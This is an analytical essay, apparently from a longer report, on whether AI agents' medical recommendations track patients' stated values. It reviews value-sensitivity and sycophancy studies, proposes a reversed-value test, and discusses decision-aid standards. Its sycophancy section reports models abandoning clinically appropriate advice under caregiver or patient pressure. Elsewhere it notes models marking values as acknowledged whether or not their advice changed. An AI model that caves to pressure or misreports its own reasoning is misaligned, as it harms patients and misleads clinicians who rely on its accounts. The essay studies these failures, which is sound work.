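In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the physician Sanjay Basu gave two cases to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu ended each case with one of 13 statements about the patient's preferences. Twelve formed opposite pairs on six subjects: quality or length of life, risk, cost, natural or conventional treatment, treatment burden, and how much the patient wanted to decide for herself. In the thirteenth, the patient had stated no preferences. Basu ran each model once on every combination of case and statement, for a total of 104 trials.

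The models also rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu used these ratings to calculate three measures:

- **Default orientation** is the model's average rating when the patient states no preference.
- **Value sensitivity** is how far the rating moves when the patient states a value, in either direction, divided by 4, the largest move the scale allows.
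- **Directional concordance** is the share of statements for which the rating moves the way the statement implies. Only eight statements count, because wanting a simple plan or a larger say doesn't imply more or less aggressive treatment.

| Model | Default orientation | Value sensitivity | Average move | Directional concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.1 points | 1.0 (8 of 8) |
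| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.7 points | 0.75 (6 of 8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.6 points | 0.75 (6 of 8) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.5 points | 0.625 (5 of 8) |

All four models marked "true" for acknowledging the patient's values every time she stated any. This means little, because their instructions were to integrate her preferences and then mark "true" or "false" for whether they had. Gemini's three misses and Claude's two were all statements that didn't change the rating. For example, neither model's rating changed when the patient needed a cheaper option. That may be reasonable, since cheaper treatment isn't always less aggressive. Gemini's rating also stayed the same for a patient who put quality of life first, which is harder to justify.

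*The Value Sensitivity Gap* describes the average moves of 0.5 to 1.1 points as 3 to 7 percent of the maximum. The maximum is 4 points, so the moves are about 13 to 27 percent of it, which matches the sensitivities in the table. Basu probably divided by 4 twice. The published percentages make the models look about a quarter as responsive as they were.

Even the corrected figures are hard to interpret, because a rating can move 4 points only if it starts at one end of the scale. Claude's default was 2, so its rating could rise by three points but fall by only one. It rose by two points for the patient who wanted to live as long as possible and fell by an average of half a point for the one who preferred quality of life. Those moves are 67 and 50 percent of the largest possible change in each direction, which is much more even than the raw sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.125.

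The default orientations suggest that the choice of model can matter more than what the patient says. For the patient with chest discomfort, GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 and Claude rated its advice 2 before either was given the patient's preferences. But nobody checked the ratings against the treatments, so the two models may have given similar advice and rated it differently. A model could also lower its rating to match the patient's preferences while still recommending the same treatment.

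The study used only two cases and ran each trial once, so a larger study could easily rank the models differently. DeepSeek's perfect concordance is particularly uncertain because three of its 26 answers were unreadable, including two that counted toward that score.

### Changing the instructions

Basu then tried six changes to the instructions on GPT-5.2, using only the chest discomfort case.

| Change | Value sensitivity | Directional concordance |
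|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 0.146 | 0.500 |
| Score each option against several criteria | 0.229 | 0.625 |
| Explain what the advice would be for opposite values | 0.229 | 0.500 |
| Follow worked examples of advice that fits a value | 0.229 | 0.500 |
| Send the advice to a second "ethics auditor" prompt | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Report its own default orientation first | 0.229 | 0.625 |

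Making the model list the patient's values first slightly lowered its sensitivity, with the rating moving by a total of 7 points across all 12 statements instead of 8. The best result was a total of 11 points, and concordance rose by one statement out of eight. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect. The auditor could not have affected the advice, because Basu recorded its criticisms but never used them to make revisions.

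The most discouraging result came from the worked examples. Concordance stayed at 0.5 even though the examples stated outright that patients who put quality of life first should get less aggressive care. A single case isn't enough to conclude that instructions don't work. The safer conclusion is that a list of the patient's values at the top of an agent's answer is no evidence that the agent used them.

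### When the measure is the recommendation itself

Other researchers have avoided self-ratings by recording which option the model chose. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. They reversed the phrases that expressed values, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment preferred the other. Three models changed their recommendation in 23 percent of trials. Rewording the phrases without changing their meaning changed the recommendation in under 9 percent of trials, and running the same case again changed it in 3 percent.

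The models were therefore responding to the values and not just to the wording. But in 77 percent of trials, reversing the values left the recommendation unchanged. Some of those recommendations probably should have stayed the same, because some of the reversed phrases concerned fairness or possible harm, and other facts in the case may have outweighed them. The published figure also counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't measure how many recommendations moved toward what the patient valued.

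Chandak and colleagues also estimated each model's default priorities by measuring how strongly four principles of medical ethics predicted its choices. Autonomy, or respecting the patient's wishes, received 44 percent of the weight among 25 American physicians but only 6 percent in GPT-5.2. It received 12 percent in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, whose usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases, so an evaluator has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. The exact weights also depend on how reviewers label the options. When other physicians relabeled them, only 6 of 12 models kept the same top principle, although GPT-5.2 remained among the models furthest from the physicians.

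In their explanations, the models mentioned most of the values on both sides of a dilemma, but they usually gave the same answer all ten times, including on cases where the physicians disagreed. A thoughtful discussion of competing values is therefore no better evidence that a recommendation responds to the patient's values than a box marked "true".

Patients may also reveal what they want through their fears. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) used 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that doctors can repair or monitor. They kept the medical facts the same and varied whether the patient expressed anxiety about treatment or about going without it.

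| Model | Patient fears | Leave alone | Treat | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | Treatment | 37 | 29 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 | No treatment | 35 | 32 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Treatment | 42 | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No treatment | 41 | 20 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Treatment | 39 | 15 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No treatment | 41 | 19 | 7 |

Opposite fears barely changed the advice. Gemini mentioned the anxiety near the start of 91 percent of its replies to patients who feared going without treatment, but it recommended treatment to fewer of them than of the patients who feared treatment. Claude's results were mixed. It advised slightly fewer of the patients who feared treatment than of those who feared going without it to leave the aneurysm alone, which runs against their fears. But it also recommended treatment to fewer of them, because it more often declined to commit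 to either option.

These models may not have failed their patients, because fear can come from a misunderstanding, and a good doctor might respond by explaining the risks and keeping the same advice. But a patient who says she would rather live with the risk of a rupture than the risk of surgery has stated a value, and the advice she receives should change more readily than it would for fear.

### Matching a stated tolerance for risk

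Language models did much better when they had only one attribute to follow. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same 1,000 questions, which they answered on behalf of three imaginary people with a risk tolerance of 0, 0.5 or 1. Each question offered four insurance plans. GPT-5 picked the plan that matched the person's risk tolerance 89.5 percent of the time. GPT-4 and an older kind of AI that looks up similar past cases both scored 89.2 percent.

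Repeating the questions for different people makes this a strong test. If the right plan always differed between the three people, a model that ignored risk tolerance could be right at most a third of the time. But the language models were nearly perfect only for the two people with extreme risk tolerance. GPT-5 must have scored at least about 69 percent for the moderate person, which would be its score if it had scored 100 percent for the other two.

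Mainali and colleagues suggest that a moderate attitude to risk is hard to describe without borrowing language from the extremes. Their method may have contributed to the problem. For each question, they asked the model five times on behalf of the right person and five times on behalf of the other two, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. This helps when people want clearly different plans, but it could penalize a moderate person's plan for also appealing to someone else. Many real patients are moderate, so testing only opposite extremes will overestimate how well a model serves them.

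The reference answers also came from a neural network's estimate of each plan's risk, and the people were synthetic. The result shows that language models can follow a single clear attribute when choosing insurance, which is simpler than weighing several values when choosing a treatment.

### Following a value or giving in to pressure

A sycophantic model, which agrees with whatever users say, would appear very sensitive to patients' values. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy with 450 cases in which a simulated caregiver sought advice for an older parent, a child or an animal. In some conversations the caregiver pressed for an option that is worse according to clinical guidance, and in others the caregiver asked neutral follow-up questions.

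Among cases where a model had answered the neutral question appropriately, they counted how often it gave inappropriate advice within five replies. Pressing for the worse option raised that rate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points across six models. Much of the inappropriate advice came after the first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7 percent of cases at first, 42 percent after one follow-up and 70 percent by the fifth reply. In one conversation, it correctly advised a parent against acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy baby who spat up. The parent repeated that medicine was the only manageable option, and the model then offered to prescribe it.

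For 112 of the eldercare cases, Mishra and colleagues compared the same request made by the patient and by the patient's adult child. Pressure raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and 33.4 points when it came from the child. The 2.0-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% CI for child minus patient, −8.3 to 4.5).

The models were not wrong to treat the two alike, since the option was a poor one whoever wanted it, but it is worrying that they rarely checked what the parent wanted. When a child pressed for the worse option, the models asked about the parent's preferences, or advised finding out, in 12.6 percent of the replies where they first gave inappropriate advice and 17.5 percent of the final replies where their advice had stayed appropriate. In a preference-sensitive decision, an agent that behaved this way could recommend a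 treatment for a father based on his daughter's values.

The size of the effect is uncertain because another language model judged the replies. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations and found that pressure raised the rate by 20 and 17 points, compared with 47 points according to the automatic judge. The trainees differed from the judge mostly in finding more mistakes in the neutral conversations.

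In children's cases where a parent with a particular manner or concern pressed for the worse option, telling the models to put the patient first reduced inappropriate advice from 57 to 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40 to 32 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,425 emergency visits in which patients pushed for care that guidelines advise against. Across 19 models, the share of visits in which the model gave in ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the odds that a model gave in over several turns were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. An agent might therefore defer to a confident doctor over the patient whose values it is supposed to follow.

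### A reversed-value test

Anyone with access to an agent can check whether its recommendations follow a patient's values:

1. Choose a decision with two medically reasonable options and write down the facts of the case.
2. Write two opposite value statements. Before running anything, record which option each one calls for.
3. Give the agent the case with each statement, and once more with neither, in separate conversations. Repeat each version about ten times.
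4. Record what the agent recommends or books, and ignore its own account of how much the patient's values influenced it.

The version with no statement shows what the agent recommends by default. The other two show whether the patient's statement moves the recommendation in the right direction, and far enough to change it when her trade-off calls for a different option. For the hypothetical cancer patient from earlier, treatment A offers three more months of life than treatment B but adds 40 percentage points to the risk of severe fatigue. The agent should recommend B if she says she would accept that extra risk only for at least five more months, and A if she says two months would be enough. An agent that recommends B in both cases fails, even if it sounds less sure in the second.

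The agent should pass a case only if it gets both versions right. Scoring the versions separately would give half marks to an agent that ignores the patient's statements.

| Agent | Statements right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommends the same option | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Follows each statement 80% of the time, independently | 80% | 64% |

A few variations can separate responsiveness to values from other reasons for a change.

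| Variation | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
| Reword the statement but keep its meaning | Recommends the same option |
| Have a relative state the relative's own preference | Asks what the patient wants |
| Have the patient press repeatedly for a medically inappropriate option | Listens, explains and keeps its advice |
| Replace the extreme statement with a moderate one | Recommends the option that fits the moderate trade-off |

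One test case is not enough, because even an agent that passes 30 out of 30 different cases could plausibly fail about one in ten similar ones. The cases should also resemble the agent's actual work. For example, a test of a booking agent might check whether it books a patient who wants to avoid surgery with a surgeon or with a doctor who offers hormone therapy.

If an agent relies on behavior to infer patients' values, the tester can run the same cases again, replacing the statements of those values with evidence such as messages or past choices from patients whose values are known. An agent that passes with the statements but fails with the evidence has misjudged the patients' values. If it also fails with the statements, better inference alone won't fix its recommendations.

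## Safeguards before an agent acts

An agent could pass a reversed-value test and still book the wrong operation for Susan, because the agent is given the patient's values in the test, but Susan has told nobody hers. The agent would need a routine for finding out what she wants before it acts. Patient decision aids already do part of this, and researchers have tested them for more than 20 years.

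### What decision aids achieve

Dawn Stacey and colleagues brought most of this evidence together for Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials. Their review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, including ones about heart treatment, cancer screening and joint replacement. Each trial compared a decision aid with usual care, which could be general information or no help.

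| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid (95% CI) | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | Moderate |
| Unsure about personal values | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | High |
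| Left the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer people (12 to 41) | 21 | High |
| Regret | No clear difference | 22 | High |

The result on matching matters most for an agent. The size of the benefit depends on how many people make a well-matched choice with usual care. If 40 of every 100 do, a decision aid would raise the number to 70; if only 20 do, it would raise the number to 35.

Witteman and colleagues reviewed values clarification exercises separately and found a much smaller effect, with about 4 mismatches prevented per 100 people. One likely reason is that the Cochrane measure requires people to be informed as well as consistent, so a decision aid can improve the result just by teaching them the facts. An agent that asked about Susan's priorities without explaining hormone therapy would probably miss much of the benefit.

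Jordan (2024) notes in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* that none of the trials reviewed measured whether patients got the health outcomes they preferred, and that there is too little evidence on whether patients keep to the option they choose. The review's search ended in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so its results come from an earlier kind of tool.

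### Standards and certification

A badly made decision aid can push patients toward one option. To prevent this, an international group of researchers, clinicians and patients maintains the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS). Volk, Lewis and colleagues published the latest version, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, in June 2026, after two rounds of voting by 202 people from 26 countries. It has 7 qualifying criteria that define a decision aid, 10 essential criteria that reduce the risk of biased decisions, and 54 optional criteria. *Toward Minimum Standards for Certifying Patient Decision Aids* set out 44 criteria for the previous version, and nearly all of the increase is in optional criteria.

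Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, list the criteria. To qualify, a tool must:

- describe the health condition
- state the decision
- identify its intended audience
- list the options, including waiting or doing nothing where relevant
- describe the benefits of each option
- describe the harms of each option
- ask patients which features matter most to them, or describe what it is like to live with the consequences

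Seven of the essential criteria apply to every aid. Each aid must use the best available evidence, involve potential users in its design, present the options in a balanced way, disclose its funding, cite its evidence, give a publication date and explain how its developers will update it. The other three apply only to screening.

These minimum criteria are too weak for an agent in two respects. First, a tool can qualify by describing the consequences without asking the patient what matters, since a formal values clarification method is optional. An agent needs the patient's answer before it acts. Second, developers must disclose their funding, but they don't have to avoid money from anyone who stands to gain from the patient's choice. A booking agent that earned a fee for each new patient could therefore meet the essential funding criterion just by disclosing the fee.

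Many existing patient decision aids don't meet even the minimum criteria. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* examined 51 aids and found that 47 percent met all seven general criteria. While 96 percent presented the options in a balanced way, only 67 percent had an update policy.

NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England's health service, published its *Standards framework for shared-decision-making support tools, including patient decision aids* in 2021. The framework requires an aid to include the option of no treatment and to present every option neutrally, including in type size. The aid should suit a reading age of 9 to 11 where possible, and help people prioritize what matters and tell others about it. NICE also states that decision aids do not advise people to choose one option over another. An agent that recommends or books a treatment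 does more than these standards were written to cover.

Washington is the only American state that certifies decision aids, according to the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aids (PDAs)*. The agency began accepting applications in April 2016, and certification lasts five years. In mid-2025, most certified aids concerned care near the end of life.

Since 2007, Washington State law has presumed that a patient gave informed consent if she and her clinician made the decision together using a certified decision aid, according to the Washington State Health Care Authority. Under the Revised Code of Washington, the patient signs an acknowledgment that describes the care they agreed on and the aid they used. She then needs clear and convincing evidence to overturn the presumption. Her signature shows that the process took place, but she may still have misunderstood the options,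 or her clinician may have misunderstood her.

A five-year certificate also makes sense only if the content stays much the same. A language model writes a new explanation for each patient, and its developer may replace the model within months. Chandak and colleagues found that a new model may give different advice, so a certifier would have to test an agent's behavior over many conversations and repeat the tests after every model change.

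### Guidance on AI in decision aids

None of the criteria that Stacey and colleagues list for IPDAS 5.0 mentions AI. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed possible uses with a panel of 20 patients, clinicians and other experts. They call for independent testing, regular rechecking, policies on transparency and patient consent, and rules that depend on the risk of each use. They also want patients and caregivers to help design the tools.

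Having a doctor approve an agent's work is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-written messages to patients that contained errors. More than half of the physicians failed to correct every error, and 35 to 45 percent submitted erroneous messages unedited. Errors about a patient's values would probably be harder to spot, because the doctor may not know them either.

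*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* calls for clinicians to disclose during consultations how AI influenced the advice, let patients challenge it, ask patients directly about their preferences, explain uncertainty in a way patients can use, and make clear who is accountable. It pairs these requirements with tests and records that a clinic could use. The framework is a proposal, so a clinic would still have to find out whether following it improves patients' decisions.

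There is little evidence on the AI tools themselves. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* finds that developers are making more AI decision aids with little evidence on how to design them fairly, though it describes AI as a promising way to simplify text and help patients reflect on their values. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a gap between surgical AI's technical performance and the evidence that it benefits patients.

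*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes a new system that collects a young patient's preferences and clinical data, then proposes up to two drug treatment plans. Asking about preferences first is a good feature, but a patient who sees only two plans can't tell whether the system left out a third that she would have liked better.

### Nine steps for an agent

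*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* advises doctors to set aside their own biases, form a provisional diagnosis of the patient's preference from data, and then refine it in conversation. An agent could adapt this method. The agent's biases would include the default recommendations it learned in training and any fee that depends on the booking. The data could include the priorities of other people who have the illness, but not those of healthy people, whose answers are a poor guide. An inference from the patient's behavior would also belong in the provisional diagnosis.

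The table expands this method into nine steps, using Susan as the example. The last column gives the support for each step when clinicians or conventional decision aids carry it out, so applying any step to an agent is an extrapolation.

| Step | What the agent would do for Susan | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inform | Explain surgery, hormone therapy and no treatment, and how heart failure affects the benefits of each | Randomized trials |
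| 2. Keep inferences provisional | Use its guess about her values only to decide what to ask | Advice to doctors |
| 3. Ask what matters | Ask what she most wants from treatment and what she most wants to avoid | Randomized trials; small effect |
| 4. Show the fit | Set each option beside her answers | Randomized trials; possibly circular |
| 5. Point out conflicts | Mention that she dreads surgery but has chosen it | Advice to doctors |
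| 6. Allow time | Wait a few days if her doctor says that is safe | Observational study |
| 7. Confirm | Ask for a clear yes to the specific booking | Professional standards |
| 8. Record the reasons | Save her answers and the options she saw | Professional standards |
| 9. Measure the match | Ask later whether she got the treatment she wanted | Measurement studies |

The Cochrane trials tested whole decision aids, so they can't show how much each step contributes. Trials of values clarification exercises provide separate evidence for steps 3 and 4.

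The agent should ask the patient what matters to her before it reveals its own guess. A patient who reads "You seem to want to avoid surgery" may agree out of politeness or because she has not thought about it, and the agent would then record its guess as her answer. The agent should also explain every reasonable option, including those it expects her to reject. Otherwise, a wrong guess could keep her from hearing about the treatment she would have chosen.

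If Susan's choice conflicts with her priorities, the agent has a reason to talk with her but not the right to overrule her. She might dread surgery and choose it anyway because she can't bear the thought of a tumor in her body. The agent should then add that priority to its list and accept her decision. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* treats an informed choice that fits the patient's stated priorities as settled, so in that case the agent would not need to infer anything.

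#### Time to think

The study of Dutch pancreatic cancer patients by Graus and colleagues gives some idea of how long a pause might last. Of the 227 patients, 169 had a reflection period before deciding. The median was four days, and half lasted between two and eight days. Among patients who used the online decision aid, 84 percent had a reflection period, compared with 61 percent of those who didn't.

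This doesn't show that having time made patients use the aid. A patient who had already decided might have wanted neither the time nor the aid, and some non-users said they had already chosen a treatment. Wanting to use the aid may also have led patients or doctors to arrange more time. Every patient who had a pause and gave an opinion on it appreciated it, but only 56 patients returned the survey.

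Waiting also gives patients time to review what the doctor said and talk with relatives. Graus and colleagues cite research in which patients forgot up to 80 percent of what doctors told them, and only half of what they did remember was accurate. Most survey respondents who used the Dutch aid at home used it with relatives. An agent could reserve an appointment that the patient can cancel, so that she keeps her place in the queue while she decides. But a doctor has to say how long it is safe to wait, since delay can harm patients with a fast-growing cancer.

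#### Confirming, recording and checking

Before confirming a treatment choice, the agent should ask the patient to explain the options in her own words. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that conventional digital tools were most useful when patients actively reviewed the information or explained it back. If a patient says that hormone therapy will remove her tumor, the agent should explain the options again, even if she is ready to press "yes".

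NICE's process ends with a formal agreement and a record that the patient receives. In Britain, PRSB's *Shared Decision Making Standard* specifies what clinicians should record about the discussion so that different record systems can share it. An agent's record should separate what the patient said from what the agent inferred, and date both. Otherwise, the next agent could mistake a guess about a missed refill for something the patient said.

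Measuring afterwards how well the treatment matched the patient's preferences would help to reveal misdiagnosed preferences that might otherwise go unnoticed. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* suggests that doctors who misread a preference should ideally find out quickly, and developers could arrange the same for agents. Developers should also follow up with patients who turned down the agent's suggestion, because those who accepted it will probably report a better match.

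### When to ask and when to act

Going through nine steps for every booking would be absurd. A simple rule can help an agent decide when a question is worthwhile. It should ask when the chance of error times the harm of an error is greater than the cost of asking:

(1 − accuracy) × harm > cost of asking

The numbers below are invented and use the same arbitrary units for harm and cost.

| Decision | Accuracy | Harm of an error | Expected harm | Cost of asking | Result |
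|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of treatment | 80% | 100 | 20 | 5 | Ask |
| Appointment time | 80% | 5 | 1 | 5 | Act |

For the treatment, acting without asking would make sense only if the agent were more than 95 percent accurate. For the appointment, asking burdens the patient as much as a wrong booking would, so asking about a single booking is never worth it. But one answer can guide many decisions. If the patient's answer to "Do you prefer mornings?" would guide ten bookings, asking could prevent an expected harm of 10 while imposing a burden of 5, so the agent should ask.

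The rule assumes that the patient's answer is always right. If her answers were wrong 8 percent of the time, asking about the treatment would reduce the expected harm from 20 to 8. That reduction of 12 would still outweigh the burden of asking. The agent also has to use its accuracy for this particular prediction, because an average of 80 percent might combine easy cases with cases where it is only guessing.

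Harm is harder to estimate than accuracy because it depends on the values the agent is unsure about. An agent that wrongly inferred that a patient didn't mind surgery would also conclude that an unwanted operation would do the patient little harm, so it would have little reason to ask first. Developers and clinicians should therefore decide in advance how much harm to assign to each type of action, considering the patients who would mind it most.

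#### Treatment that can't be undone

Irreversible treatment needs the patient's explicit consent, however accurate the agent is. If an unwanted mastectomy has a harm of 10,000, an agent that was more than 99.95 percent accurate could go ahead without asking under the rule. An evaluator would need about 6,000 correct predictions in a row to be 95 percent confident that an agent was that accurate, and even then the result might not apply to a new kind of patient.

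Even a perfect prediction of a patient's values wouldn't give an agent permission to act, because a patient who can decide has the right to do so herself. If she can't, the agent should turn to her surrogate and doctors.

Leaving a patient untested or untreated can also have irreversible effects. An agent might cancel a biopsy because it infers that the patient dislikes tests, or let the best time for treatment pass while it waits for her reply. In such cases, it should contact her again or alert someone who can reach her.

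### When advice changes what patients want

An agent can also change the preference it is trying to learn. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 189 patients with advanced cancer in an emergency department to read advice written by a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek. They measured the change in each patient's score on a questionnaire about care preferences.

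The AI-written advice had about the same effect as the clinician's. The average change was 0.35 points higher with ChatGPT than in the clinician group (95% CI −0.24 to 0.94) and 0.10 points lower with DeepSeek (−0.75 to 0.56). Yu and colleagues had set 1.7 points as the largest shortfall that would still count as no worse. They conclude that AI advice also brought higher satisfaction, but in their results satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

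All three groups received advice, so the trial can't show how much any of it changed patients' minds. A larger change also doesn't mean better advice, because a preference should change only if the new one fits the patient's values better. The trial didn't measure that fit, only the size of the change, readability and satisfaction. The result is also a reason for caution, because an AI that gives the wrong advice may influence patients as much as a doctor would.

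An AI system can influence a patient's decision before the patient sees any advice. Olenski (2026), in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, asks what consent means if the system has already determined which choices the patient sees. Olenski argues that patients should be able to find out when AI is influencing an important decision, correct what it has missed, question its output and reach a person with the authority to reconsider.

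An agent has reason to record a patient's values before recommending a treatment, because its advice may change them. If it records them only afterwards, her treatment may perfectly match values that the agent talked her into, and any score based on that match would be worthless. Comparing her answers before and after the advice would show whether they changed, and asking her why could reveal whether she had learned something or just deferred to a confident tone.

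### Labels for a model's default values

An agent has to start from some default when a patient hasn't stated her values. The RAISE Symposium proposed that developers disclose these defaults on "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels on food. According to *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the labels would cover values about resource distribution and business interests, as well as values about an individual's care, such as how much weight the model gives to quality of life or to avoiding risk.

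A single label for each model would be too crude. In Basu's tests, GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the chest discomfort case but 3 in the cancer case. DeepSeek-R1 rated its advice 3 in both. One case per specialty can't establish a model's default, but the difference suggests labels would need a separate entry for each specialty. The RAISE group also concluded that no existing organization has all the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics needed to manage the labels.

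A model's default also shows little about how it responds to what a patient says. Two models could both lean toward surgery, but only one might change its advice for a patient who dreads it. A label would be more useful if it also gave the share of pairs the model passes in a reversed-value test, the model version, and the date. Such a label would probably help hospitals choosing an agent more than it would help patients, because a patient can't easily tell what an average score means for her own decision.

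### Patients who want fewer questions or a recommendation

Too many questions could wear patients out, especially those who are ill. Decision aids add little to the length of a consultation. In the Cochrane trials, using one beforehand made no clear difference, and using one during the visit added about 1.5 minutes. These figures exclude the time patients spend at home. The Dutch patients used their online aid for a median of two sessions, at a median of 50 minutes per session. Ten percent found the printed handout overwhelming and 4 percent found it confusing, while others avoided the online aid because they expected it to be too confronting.

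An agent can reduce the burden of answering questions by asking only when a decision depends on the answers, and by reusing recent answers after quickly checking that they still hold. It can also accept standing permission for small, reversible actions, such as booking any weekday morning appointment with the patient's usual doctor. For a major decision, it can offer a short version first and let the patient ask for more. But a patient who skips the questions hasn't consented to the agent's guess, so the agent should not book an irreversible treatment.

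Other patients want someone to tell them what to do. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* says that patients who ask for a recommendation should get one without being made to feel inferior. An agent can reconcile this with NICE's rule that decision aids don't advise by explaining the options neutrally and recommending one only when the patient asks. The doctor in the BMJ article first confirms the patient's priorities, then makes the recommendation and asks whether it feels right. An agent could do the same and give its reason, so that the patient can see where it has misunderstood her: "You said you most want to avoid an operation, so hormone therapy seems to fit best."

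Some patients will want that recommendation from a person. Moser, Buchecker and colleagues surveyed 400 German radiotherapy patients for *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source* (2025). About two-thirds expected to keep trusting physicians more than language models even as the models improved, and 71.5 percent agreed that the models could not fully replace talking with a physician. The survey ended in February 2025, and 82 percent of the patients had never used such a model, so opinions may have changed since. An agent should still offer to arrange a conversation with a doctor or nurse, and pass on the patient's answers so she doesn't have to repeat them.
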